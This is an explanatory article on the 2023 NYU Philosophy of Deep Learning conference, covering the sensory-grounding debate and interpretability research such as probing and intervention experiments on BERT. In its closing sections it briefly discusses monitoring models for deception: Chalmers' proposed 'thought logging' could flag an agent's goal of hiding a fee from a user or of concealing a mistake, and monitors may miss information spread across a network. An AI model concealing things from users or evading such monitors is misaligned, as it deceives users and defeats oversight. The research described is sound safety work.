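# The 2023 NYU Philosophy of Deep Learning conference and the community that followed

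## What the March 2023 conference was and how it was put together

*The Philosophy of Deep Learning* was a conference at New York University (NYU) from 24 to 26 March 2023. It covered what deep neural networks (the kind of program behind most recent artificial intelligence) can do, whether they represent or understand anything, and how they compare with human minds. Ned Block and David Chalmers, philosophers of mind at NYU, organised it with Raphaël Millière, then at Columbia University. There was a public debate on the Friday evening and talks over the weekend. The sponsors, none of them AI companies, were NYU's Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness, Columbia's Center for Science and Society, and Millière's programme at Columbia, the Presidential Scholars in Society and Neuroscience.

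The conference website said the focus would be on the philosophy of cognitive science, which examines what scientific explanations of thinking, language and perception assume and show, rather than on AI ethics and safety. (AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems.) The booklet for The Philosophy of Deep Learning lists 35 presenters, only one of them from a safety organisation: Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, who presented "Why Cognitive Science Does Not Help AI Progress". Ethics was not excluded entirely, as a poster by Nedah Nemati of Columbia addressed ethical problems with using language models as stand-ins for human research subjects. The hosts also had experience with the topic. The same NYU centre had co-sponsored a conference on the ethics of AI in 2016, and the speakers listed on NYU's *Past Events* page include Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell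 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all well known for their warnings about advanced AI.

### Deep neural networks and language models

A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a new number on. The first layer receives the data, such as the pixels of a picture, and the last produces an answer. Depth helps because later layers can build complex features out of the simpler ones that earlier layers have picked out. Training sets the weights. A procedure compares the network's answer with the right one, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this on a great many examples. Deep learning is the practice of training such networks. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in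 the Age of Deep Learning*, dates its rise from the mid-2000s and credits better training techniques, huge datasets from the internet and more computing power.

A large language model (LLM) is a deep neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the steps. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For GPT-4, "metaphysics" becomes "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then weighs how much each earlier token bears on the current one. This operation, called self-attention, lets it identify what an "it" refers to, for instance. Finally, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. After "The cat is on the", a trained model might give "mat" the highest probability. A model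 starts with random weights and guesses no better than chance, but it predicts well after billions of corrections. To write, it adds a predicted token to the text and predicts again.

This training does not reward a model for producing true or useful text over any other kind, so developers usually train it further. People rank several of its answers to the same request, a second model learns from the rankings to score answers, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a large part of why chatbots follow instructions.

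### An old quarrel and new evidence

Philosophers were arguing about neural networks long before the networks worked well. On the classical view, thinking is computation over symbols according to rules, much like an ordinary program. Connectionists held that networks of simple units are a better model. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical view by posing a dilemma for connectionists. They argued that thought is systematic, in that a person who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog", because they have the parts and a way of recombining them. A network that lacks such parts cannot explain systematic thought, while a network that has them is merely the hardware running a symbol system, and the explanation lies in the symbols.

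Connectionists answered that human thought is less tidy than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, or that a network might combine parts in its own way, without classical symbols. The second answer was hard to support for a long time because the networks of the day did poorly. Results on SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake (later one of the debaters in New York) and Marco Baroni published in 2018, illustrate how the evidence changed. SCAN pairs commands such as "jump twice" with sequences of actions, and holds back some combinations of familiar words for testing. Millière and Buckner report that early networks did much worse on the new combinations than on the old ones, and that many later models based on self-attention reached good to perfect accuracy.

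That does not resolve the dilemma, because a follower of Fodor can accept the scores and reply that the network must have learned to run a symbol system. Behaviour alone is not enough to decide between this and the connectionist reading, so researchers have to look at what happens inside the network.

Block had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In 1981 he imagined a machine, since nicknamed "Blockhead", whose makers had stored in advance a sensible reply to anything a questioner might say. It would talk just like an adult human, but hardly any philosopher would call it intelligent, because it only looks answers up. A program trained on much of the internet raises the same worry. Millière and Buckner treat the idea that language models work like Blockhead as the default hypothesis, but argue that the evidence defeats it, because the models can reproduce their training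 text but also blend patterns from it into new output. Both lectured at the conference and take a side in the debate, since they think there is a good answer to the classical critique of neural networks.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, ten days before the debate. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, reported that the new model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. Some presenters evidently revised their abstracts after submissions closed in January. Philippe Verreault-Julien's abstract in the booklet, for example, discusses GPT-4.

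NYU had hosted events on related questions before ChatGPT was released, so the conference was not a reaction to it. In 2017, the NYU centre held a debate between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the psychologist Gary Marcus over how much built-in structure AI needs. In October 2022, Chalmers gave a public talk at NYU on whether large language models are sentient. LMU München also held a workshop, *Epistemology and Theory of Machine Learning*, on 23 and 24 March 2023, and its second day coincided with the 2023 debate in New York.

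### The questions and the programme

Field-building is deliberate work to give a research area people, shared questions, meetings, jobs and money. *Field building*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, lists conferences as an example. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, lists events where people learn about a topic, make connections and start projects together. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked into the early growth of several fields, from bioethics to cryonics, and concluded that funding workshops and conferences often works for a young academic field. This is encouraging but weak evidence about any single meeting, because case histories cannot show how a field would have grown without such meetings.

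Block, Chalmers and Millière advertised the conference as a way to better understand AI systems, not as field-building, but they gave it eight questions that could serve as an agenda for a young field. Four concern abilities: which cognitive capacities deep learning systems have now, which they might have later, whether a large language model could genuinely understand language, and what separates current systems from human-level cognition. Two concern how the systems work. They ask what representations one can ascribe to a network (a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be wrong about it) and how to develop a theory of these systems. The last two are about what studying machines and people can teach us about each other, and how deep learning bears on old disputes such as the one between rationalism and empiricism. None of the questions mentions danger, but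 anyone checking whether a system is safe would need answers to several of them.

The programme, by the booklet, was as follows.

| Part | Day | Presenters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on sensory grounding | Friday | 6 | two hours in all |
| Main lectures | Saturday and Sunday | 5 | 70 minutes each |
| Symposium on representation | Saturday | 4 | 25 minutes each |
| Posters | Saturday | 11 | 75 minutes in all |
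| Panel on deep learning and cognitive science | Saturday | 5 | 10 minutes each, then 70 of discussion |
| Symposium on the capacities of language models | Sunday | 4 | 25 minutes each |
| Total | | 35 | |

No name appears twice. NYU's own list of speakers omits Nemati's poster, which would bring the total to 34.

The debate was about whether language models need sensory grounding, a connection between symbols and the world through perception or bodily action, to mean and understand anything. Cameron Buckner of the University of Houston gave the first lecture on Saturday. He argued that deep learning's proper ancestors are Locke, Hume and William James, for whom general faculties such as memory and attention turn experience into abstract knowledge, and that critics are wrong to associate it with the cruder empiricism of the behaviourists. Rosa Cao of Stanford asked whether a network explains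 human performance by matching it. On Sunday, Nicholas Shea of the University of London spoke on logical reasoning, Millière spoke on how networks combine meanings, and Grace Lindsay of NYU proposed trying out the methods of neuroscience on artificial networks. The Saturday and Sunday sessions ran one at a time in one room, so the philosophers and scientists heard the same talks.

According to the affiliations in the booklet, 29 of the 35 presenters came from universities alone. LeCun (NYU and Meta), Ellie Pavlick (Brown and Google) and Tal Linzen (NYU and Google) had both university and company affiliations. Ishita Dasgupta of DeepMind and Ida Momennejad of Microsoft Research came from companies only, and Long was listed with neither a university nor a company. Ten presenters were from NYU and three from Columbia, together more than a third of the total.

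Disciplines are harder to count because the booklet omits job titles, but Columbia University's event page, *The Philosophy of Deep Learning*, lists them for 13 of the speakers. Going by the first field in each title, four were in philosophy, three in psychology, one in linguistics and two in computer or data science. The other three titles name no department. These were the better-known speakers, so the figures are weak evidence about the rest. Of the 22 abstracts that the booklet prints in full, five centre on the presenter's own experiment or mathematical proof, and four of those five were for posters. The lectures and symposium talks were overwhelmingly arguments, even when the speaker was a scientist.

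### Who could take part

The organisers filled part of the programme through an open call. Their *CFP* on PhilEvents, a philosophy listings site, asked for abstracts of 500 to 750 words by 22 January 2023 for "a few short talks and poster presentations". Authors had to anonymise them for blind review, and the organisers particularly encouraged graduate students and early-career researchers to submit. The two symposia and the posters made up 19 places, more than half the programme. Most of these probably went to people who answered the call, since Columbia's event page lists none of the 19 as speakers.

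This was a change from an earlier one-day workshop that Chalmers and Herman Cappelen had organized at NYU on interpretable AI and the metaphysics of content (what gives an AI system's internal states their meaning).

ConceptLab, the University of Oslo group that co-hosted the workshop, describes it as "invitation only", with five talks and a closing round table. The 2023 conference had an open call, so people the organisers did not know could take part. However, the call seems to have brought in nobody from industry, since all five presenters with company ties were in the debate or on the panel.

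Attendance was free, but registration filled up, and a ticket did not guarantee a seat. The organisers could not pay travel costs for people whose talks or posters they accepted, so the meeting was cheap mainly for those who lived nearby. As one might expect, five of the eleven poster presenters came from NYU or Columbia.

Everyone else could watch a Zoom livestream but could not ask questions. The organisers also posted the abstracts online and recordings of the sessions on YouTube, so people who missed the conference could follow most of it later.

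In *my question on the debate on whether language models require sensory grounding* (2023), a blog post from the same night, an in-person attendee recounts that the Friday debate ended before their turn to ask a question. The attendee writes that the evening felt more like separate talks on a similar subject than a debate, and suggests giving speakers a common list of questions before they prepare their slides.

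## The debate on whether language models need senses to understand

The Friday debate was about an argument that Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, states in three lines:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers rejects the argument, but the worry behind it is old. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in an AI system come to mean anything. Defining a symbol by other symbols only postpones the question, so Harnad thought the definitions had to end in perception, with "red" connected to seeing red. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related case against language models. They took meaning to be a relation between language and the world outside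 it. Text alone provides only one side of that relation, so in their view a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Both premises are open to objection. Text input might count as a sense, since the world affects the model through it, and some newer models also process images and sound. Or thought might not require senses at all, as Chalmers argues.

### The two sides

Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning, all of NYU, argued the "yes" side. Browning and LeCun had written in a 2022 essay that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality but that this reality could be simulated, which is a looser requirement than the word "sensory" suggests. Lake gave a qualified yes. He and the psychologist Gregory Murphy had argued that word meaning must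 be grounded in perception and action, in both people and machines. This claim about word meaning is narrower than the claim that a system without senses cannot think.

Ellie Pavlick, Chalmers and the psychologist Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued that language models do not need senses to understand. Pavlick's research offered some evidence for this. According to Chalmers, she and her colleagues found that a model trained on text about colours or spatial directions arranges them internally in nearly the same pattern as a model that also processes images.

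Chalmers split the question into four. His slides, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), give these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do language models need sensory grounding for thinking and understanding? | No |
| Do they need it for some sorts of thinking and understanding? | Yes |
| Do they need it to perform well enough on cognitive tasks? | No |
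| Do current language models understand? | Mu |

"Mu" is a reply from Zen Buddhism that rejects the question. Chalmers distinguished behaving as if one understands, which current models may do, from having the experience of understanding, which they may not. Beyond that, he said, whether they "really" understand becomes at some point a dispute about words. *My question on the debate on whether language models require sensory grounding*, written by an attendee, similarly complained that nobody that evening clearly defined understanding or said how to tell whether a system has it.

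### Could anything think without senses?

Chalmers's fuller case began as a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association on 6 January 2023, eleven weeks before the debate. He evidently revised it, as the published text discusses GPT-4. In it he argues against what he calls the sense-thought thesis, that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense, though not still having it. He counts input from the environment, sensory experience and picture-like representation each as sensing, which makes the thesis harder to refute. He concedes that a human born without any working senses would very likely never come to think, but his question is about all possible thinkers, including machines.

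In the classic example, the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his vision covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses and has no mental imagery. It might begin with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and eventually proving that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in that description looks contradictory, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, which he calls a defeater.

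A defeater could come from a discovery about what thinking really is. Suppose every real case of thinking turned out to depend on some underlying state that requires senses. The pure thinker would then be doing something else that merely resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that a schminker meets every ordinary condition for thinking and would be on a par with us anyway. He also doubts that science has found any such hidden state, and considers five theories that might supply one:

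- *Concepts consist partly of sensory representations.* This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and the evidence on abstract concepts mostly points the other way.
- *Thought depends on relations to the environment.* Thinking about water may require some contact with water, but no similar argument shows that thinking about two plus two requires contact with anything.
- *Thinking extends into tools such as notebooks.* Chalmers and Andy Clark are known for defending this idea, but their argument assumes that some thinking happens without tools.
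- *Thinking involves the body.* Recent reviews favour the view that some of it does, over the view that all of it does.
- *Thinking involves motor action.* Arithmetic may need mental acts, but it is hard to see why it would need the ability to move.

In each case Chalmers accepts that the theory holds for some thoughts but denies that it holds for all. He calls these arguments "far from conclusive", and they do rely heavily on intuitions about arithmetic.

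He also concedes that a pure thinker could not fully grasp redness, pain or loudness, or know how to ride a bicycle, and that its idea of space might be purely mathematical. It could not think of a perceived object as "that", and it could arguably think about Barack Obama only under a description that happened to fit him. Language helps with the last problem. Most people who can think about Obama have never met him, and a being that reads and writes can likewise pick up his name from text that traces back, through its writers, to him.

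A defender of grounding can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that language models think. Avicenna's man comes into existence with his mind fully developed, whereas a language model has to get any concepts it has from text. The possibility of a thinker without senses does not show that text is enough to produce one. Chalmers himself says that text about sensory processes gives models an indirect sort of sensory grounding, so the models may still depend on the senses of the people who wrote it. How much grounding they can get this way is partly an empirical question.

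In *Large Language Models are impressive but we still need grounding*, the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen compares people and models on the same tasks, including reasoning about other minds. He argues that explaining human cognition still requires grounding, even though the models rival human performance. Chalmers could agree, since his argument leaves open how human minds work.

### What a model can get from text

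At the conference, Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen presented a test based on the idea that if text-only models have no connection to the world, their internal representations should have nothing in common with those of models trained on pictures. The published version, *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023), compared 14 language models with 14 vision models. For each concept, the researchers averaged a vision model's internal activations over many pictures of it, and a language model's activations for the word over sentences from Wikipedia. This gave each concept a position in both models' spaces. They then used 70% of the concepts to find the rotation that best aligned the two spaces, and tested it on the rest.

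With the best pair of models, the right word was among the 100 of 79,059 candidates nearest to the rotated picture 64.1% of the time, and was the nearest about 5% of the time. The baselines, which used chance, word length and frequency, or shuffled words, all scored below 1%. Larger language models did better. The best vision model had learned from pictures labelled by category, which might have given it some information about how language divides things up, but one trained without labels still reached roughly 55%.

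This is good evidence that text carries much of the structure of the visible world, but weaker evidence that a model can work out on its own which words refer to which things. The rotation needs some matched pairs of words and pictures to start from, and the researchers found no algorithm that worked without them. The system Bender and Koller imagined, with a pile of text and a pile of photos but no connection between the two, would still be unable to match them. However, it may not need many connections, as 297 pairs were enough for results well above chance. The Philosophy of Deep Learning booklet also records an objection from computer scientist Yoav Goldberg that training data includes material, such as code and tables, that gives grounding instructions. Søgaard replied that simpler word models, which rely on more abstract patterns, suggest such material plays a minor role.

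William Merrill, then at NYU, presented a mathematical argument that text contains traces of meaning. The proof, in Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), is about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not vice versa.

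The simplest version imagines speakers who pick at random from the sentences they believe. Write p(x, y) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. The theorem is that x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) = p(x, x).

A speaker who has just said that John has at least two cats also believes he has at least one, so is as likely to say next that he has at least one as to repeat the first sentence. But a speaker who has just said that John has at least one cat is less likely to add that he has at least two than to repeat the first sentence, because the speaker may think John has only one cat and would then never say he has two.

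Real people do not talk like this, so the main theorem assumes "Gricean" speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative and brief and gain nothing by repeating what the listener already knows. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the text stops there. Roughly, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. The proof also assumes an ideal model that has learned all these probabilities perfectly. Estimating them by counting sentences would take about 10 billion sentences for four-word examples, roughly what GPT-3 trained on, and ten million times more for ten-word ones. The experiments in the paper used an artificial language with seven utterances, and the authors doubted that the language models of the time could pass the test on ordinary English.

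In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether entailment between sentences can be detected from the probabilities language models assign to them. Using models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, they detected entailment well above chance, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The theory holds that people avoid saying what they have already implied, so implied sentences should be less likely than others, but the models mostly rated them as more likely. A search through books, news and reviews suggested that this is because people are much more redundant than Gricean speakers, for instance when they explain themselves. Models therefore do pick up something about entailment from text, though the original theory of how they do so does not fit most ordinary writing. Because entailment is a relation between sentences, Harnad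 could accept this result and still ask what connects the sentences to the things they describe.

Patrick Butlin, then at Oxford, had argued that language models' representations are only about language, because what a representation is about depends on its function and language models perform only linguistic tasks. By the time of the conference, he had begun to doubt this argument. On this view, a model could not understand "skin" because its task depends on the word "skin" and not on skin. The argument is based on tasks rather than senses, so a camera would help only if it changed the model's task.

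Butlin gave three objections to his own argument. First, facts about the world can be useful even for a purely linguistic task. Second, further training on human feedback makes a model's function less clear, since developers now also reward it for being helpful. Third, people think about many things that they only ever talk about. Results from Søgaard's team give some support to the first objection, because a model trained to predict words developed a structure resembling the visible world. That resemblance is not enough to show that the model represents skin, however, and Butlin concluded that his general principles could not settle the matter without more detailed analysis.

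### LeCun's five-year prediction

LeCun also predicted at the debate that within five years nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, as nearly all chatbots did. His reasoning, recorded in posts that 基素 collected in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, was that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer would be correct about 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time.

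LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error and that a model can never recover from a mistake. Recent progress counts against these assumptions. His formula implies that answers get worse as a model generates more tokens, but *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) attributes much of the progress to further training and to more computation at the time of answering, and notes that both involve generating more tokens.

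The prediction runs until March 2028, and so far the evidence goes against it. A September 2026 survey, *Diffusion Language Models for Mobile Edge Agentic AI*, still describes autoregressive models as the dominant kind. The main alternative is the diffusion model, which refines many tokens in parallel. Companies now sell diffusion models, which are faster, but whether they can be more intelligent is still open. If they replaced autoregressive models, LeCun would be proved right about the method but not about grounding, since diffusion models can also learn from text alone.

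LeCun has changed his forecast of when current language models will be replaced. Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025) reports that he expected this to happen within three to five years, between 2028 and 2030. He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to predict what happens in the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considers language models a dead end.

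### Models that process images and sound

Many leading models now accept images and sound, so it is no longer obvious that they lack sensory capacities. Chalmers thinks that whether a model senses depends on which feature of sensing matters. If it is input, text-only models already had that, but if it is experience, nobody knows whether either kind of model has any. He also points out that pictures and text both reach the network as strings of numbers, which it processes in similar ways, so it is puzzling why a picture should give it a concept of red when text does not. He is tentatively inclined to say that a text-only model given a picture spelled out as text might be sensing in some form.

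Chalmers notes that the text-only and image-processing versions of GPT-4 usually got the same or very similar marks on exams such as law school tests. He takes this as some evidence that sensing does not raise thinking to a new level. But one would least expect vision to help on written exams. LeCun points to driving instead. In October 2026, as IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, he granted that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, but pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours while no company has built a fully self-driving car.

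Learning what words refer to may be the easier part of understanding language. Wai Keen Vong of NYU had a poster at the conference about a network trained on video from a camera that one child wore from 6 to 25 months old, and on the speech the child heard. The network learned many links between words and objects from tens of noisy examples each, and applied them to unfamiliar pictures.

Action is closer to what LeCun has in mind, but there is still little evidence about it. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) compares how small networks trained on both language and action represent 108 actions with how other models represent them. The small networks' representations closely matched those of several text-only models, and matched them better than those of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Text evidently contains a lot of information about how actions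 relate to each other, though a model can learn this and still be unable to perform any of them.

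## Research on what models represent, and the meetings that continued it

The conference's closest link to AI safety was the question of what neural networks represent. Developers can read everything a chatbot writes, but the text is weak evidence of what the model has computed. If they could tell what a model represents, believes or aims at, they could check whether its words match its internal states. They might notice, for example, that a model recommends code as secure while internally classifying it as faulty.

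Jacqueline Harding of Stanford spoke in Saturday's symposium on whether probes discover representations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property of the input from a model's internal activations, the numbers its units pass on. Machine-learning researchers often call any activations "representations", so every network has them in that sense, but philosophers usually mean something more demanding. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, posted that June, Harding (2023) worked out how to test for representations in the philosophers' sense.

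### Harding's three criteria

Take a property such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Harding proposes that a component of a model represents it if three things hold:

- *Information.* The component's activations carry information about the property.
- *Use.* The model uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation.* The activations can get the property wrong for a particular input.

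Harding draws these conditions from existing philosophical accounts, including one by Nicholas Shea, who lectured on the Sunday. She treats them as building blocks for a theory rather than as a definition, and her contribution is to turn each one into an experiment.

For information, she uses a standard measure:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the property, h is the activations, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula measures how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large network, but a probe's expected loss (a measure of its error) is never lower than H(Z | h), so subtracting that loss from H(Z) gives a minimum for the information. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of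 information about the property.

However, information alone is easy to come by. Stephan Pohl of NYU noted in the abstract for his poster in *The Philosophy of Deep Learning* that a sentence already carries all the information about its subject, and processing it cannot add more. A network can make that information easier to read off. A powerful probe might compute the grammar itself from activations that merely preserve the words, so Harding prefers the simplest probes that succeed. Even those can find information the model ignores. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but nobody uses that information to navigate.

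Testing whether a model uses information about grammatical number therefore requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. The researcher reduces that information, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Without the information about number, it should give them about 50% each. If it instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it might do worse at its task, but it would still be getting the number right. The researcher would probably have damaged something else, such as information about tense.

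The test for misrepresentation starts with an error by the model. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT, an older language model from Google, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the explanation gains support. If the rating doesn't improve, those activations were not the source of the error.

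### Turning "is" into "are"

Tal Linzen, who was on the Saturday panel, later ran an experiment similar in design to Harding's. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) gave BERT sentences with the verb missing, such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". The correct verb is "is", which agrees with "author", even though the plural "teachers" is nearer.

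At each layer, BERT holds 768 numbers for each position in the sentence. Hao and Linzen trained a probe to separate singular from plural subjects and noted the direction in this 768-dimensional space that the probe relied on. They removed that direction, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process until they had up to eight directions. Then they changed the activations h by the rule

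h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

where each b is one of the directions and each λ is how far h extends along it. Setting α to 1 erases the number, and setting it to 2 produces a mirror image. The strongest effects came with α at 5, which pushes the activations four times as far out on the opposite side.

With this change at layer 8, the share of cases in which BERT chose the right verb fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. If the change had only damaged the model, BERT would have been guessing and would have been right about 50% of the time, so the change must have reversed the grammatical number in most cases. Twenty-five other versions of BERT, trained from different random starting points, gave similar results.

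The position where BERT stored the subject's number also varied with the sentence and the layer. When the subject was the only cue, changing the activations at its position in the early layers was enough to switch the verb between singular and plural. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" is a second cue, and changing the activations at the subject had no effect because BERT had spread the information over several positions. By the last layers, the information had moved to the gap where the verb belonged. A researcher who checked only the subject's position could easily have concluded that BERT does not use number at all, and anyone monitoring a model for something more worrying could make the same mistake.

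Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects. The same change left BERT's predictions intact for words that have no grammatical number, while a change along eight random directions made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, about 53 times worse. This partly meets Harding's requirement that an intervention change nothing else. Nobody can check every other property, and Harding accepts that experiments will only approximate her tests, so evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

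Harding also worked on an older experiment that addresses misrepresentation. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied an earlier type of network and traced when and where information about grammatical number became corrupted before the network chose the wrong verb. Intervening on the activations during difficult sentences sharply raised accuracy. Together, the two experiments cover a version of each criterion, though in different models.

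Grammatical number is an easy case because it has two values and researchers know the right one for every sentence. They have no comparable set of labelled examples of intent to deceive.

### Maps and look-up tables

Yetman accepts most of Harding's account but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants misrepresentation to help explain failure, as representation explains success. But a driver who stays on the highways can get around Toronto with a map that is right only about the highways, and a driver with an accurate map can get lost by holding it the wrong way round. Success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on the representation's accuracy.

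Yetman also objects that Harding ties representations to particular tasks. Someone's map of Toronto helps explain all their journeys there, not just the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This objection seems to me the more serious one for safety, because a monitor is most useful if what it detects means the same thing in untested situations.

Both accounts require models to do more than look up answers, which is all Block's imagined machine does, and Yetman describes two experiments that suggest they do. In one, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and held back a quarter of the possible game tree. The model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when they tested it on games of every kind. In the other, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from a different part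 of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against about 13% by chance. The model scored 36% after they rotated the whole colour space, which kept the relations between colours but changed the pairings, so memorised pairings would not have helped.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also uses the Othello model as a case study, and concludes that if representing something means carrying information about it, language models face no special obstacle to representing the world. Harding, more cautiously, lets the experimenter specify the task, which leaves open whether a model's representations are about the world or only about language.

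### Fuzzy variable binding

To tell "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog", a model has to keep track of who did what to whom. On the classical view, this requires variables, as in algebra. A rule such as "x chased y" has two slots and works the same way whichever nouns fill them.

In his Sunday lecture, Millière argued that language models combine meanings differently, by what he called "fuzzy variable binding". The models represent words as vectors (long lists of numbers) rather than separate symbols, and self-attention mixes information from one word's vector into another's in varying proportions. The vector for "cat" might then carry both the word's meaning and, to some degree, the information that the cat is being chased. Millière held that models learn systematic rules for doing this during training, without becoming classical symbol systems. If he is right, connectionists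 have an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

A follower of Fodor could reply that fuzzy binding is just classical binding done imprecisely. A model's errors might help distinguish the two. A strict rule should handle "the sofa chased the senator" as easily as the sentence about the dog, whereas a fuzzy one might do worse with unusual fillers. But a noisy classical system could make similar errors, so this question also requires evidence from inside the model. Millière and Buckner discuss such evidence, drawn from interventions, in the second part of their *Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, also from 2024. They also raise concerns about secrecy, which is a practical obstacle here because Harding's tests require access to a model's activations.

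One philosopher, who had joined Buckner and Millière at a roundtable in 2024, did not welcome the return of this dispute. In a 2025 blog post, *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, the philosopher complained that even GPT-4o struggled with the problems of earlier networks. Far more capable models have since appeared, so that complaint needs new evidence. The philosopher also argued that large investments now depend on how people see these systems and that philosophers should take this into account, a point that has aged better.

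### Whether matching people explains them

A model could pass all of Harding's tests and still reveal little about human minds, a problem Rosa Cao addressed in her lecture. One natural way to tell whether a network captures a human ability or just mimics it is to look for internal representations like ours that play similar roles, but Cao pointed out that attributing content to human brain states involves assumptions and explanatory choices that are just as contentious. She suspected that the difference between capturing and mimicking is one of degree, and suggested asking which aspects of an ability a model captures, how well, and under what assumptions.

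BERT, for example, usually fills in a missing verb with the correct singular or plural form, and it uses an internal state for number to do so. However, its input includes the words after the gap as well as those before it, while a person listening to a sentence hears one word at a time. BERT might therefore be a good model of which cues determine the verb's form but a poor model of how people process those cues.

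### From representations to beliefs and values

Safety researchers would like to know, for instance, whether a model believes that it is being tested or wants to hide a mistake. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition such as "this is a test". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal workings, should try to identify these attitudes. They are central to how we explain people, and he expects the same to be true for AI.

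He proposes "thought logging" as a central challenge, which means building systems that record an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. A log for an agent booking a flight might include the goal of finding the cheapest fare and the belief that the user must arrive by noon. It could also show warning signs, such as the goal of keeping the user from noticing a fee.

Existing methods fall well short of this. A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features, can show that a concept is active but not what the model believes about it. Models can write out their reasoning, but that text may not match the computation that produced their answers.

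Another objection is that models may have no beliefs to log. Yetman cites Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who set four conditions for a belief-like state in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. If an internal marker of truth worked for geography but not for medicine, it would fail the uniformity condition, and a log based on it would be misleading. Chalmers could reply that an imperfect log is still useful, but its users would need to know where it fails.

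Even the basic vocabulary is unsettled. Yetman credits Iwan Williams and colleagues (2025) with pointing out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the internal state and sometimes for what it represents. Anders Søgaard, who spoke in the same symposium as Harding, co-wrote their *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, which argues that philosophers should be continuing partners in the research. In *Representation in LLMs*, Fintan Mallory, another of the symposium's speakers, has since drawn a related distinction between the ways a medium can vary and the variations that a system's operations are sensitive to. Only those variations determine the format of a representation, which fits Harding's insistence on use.

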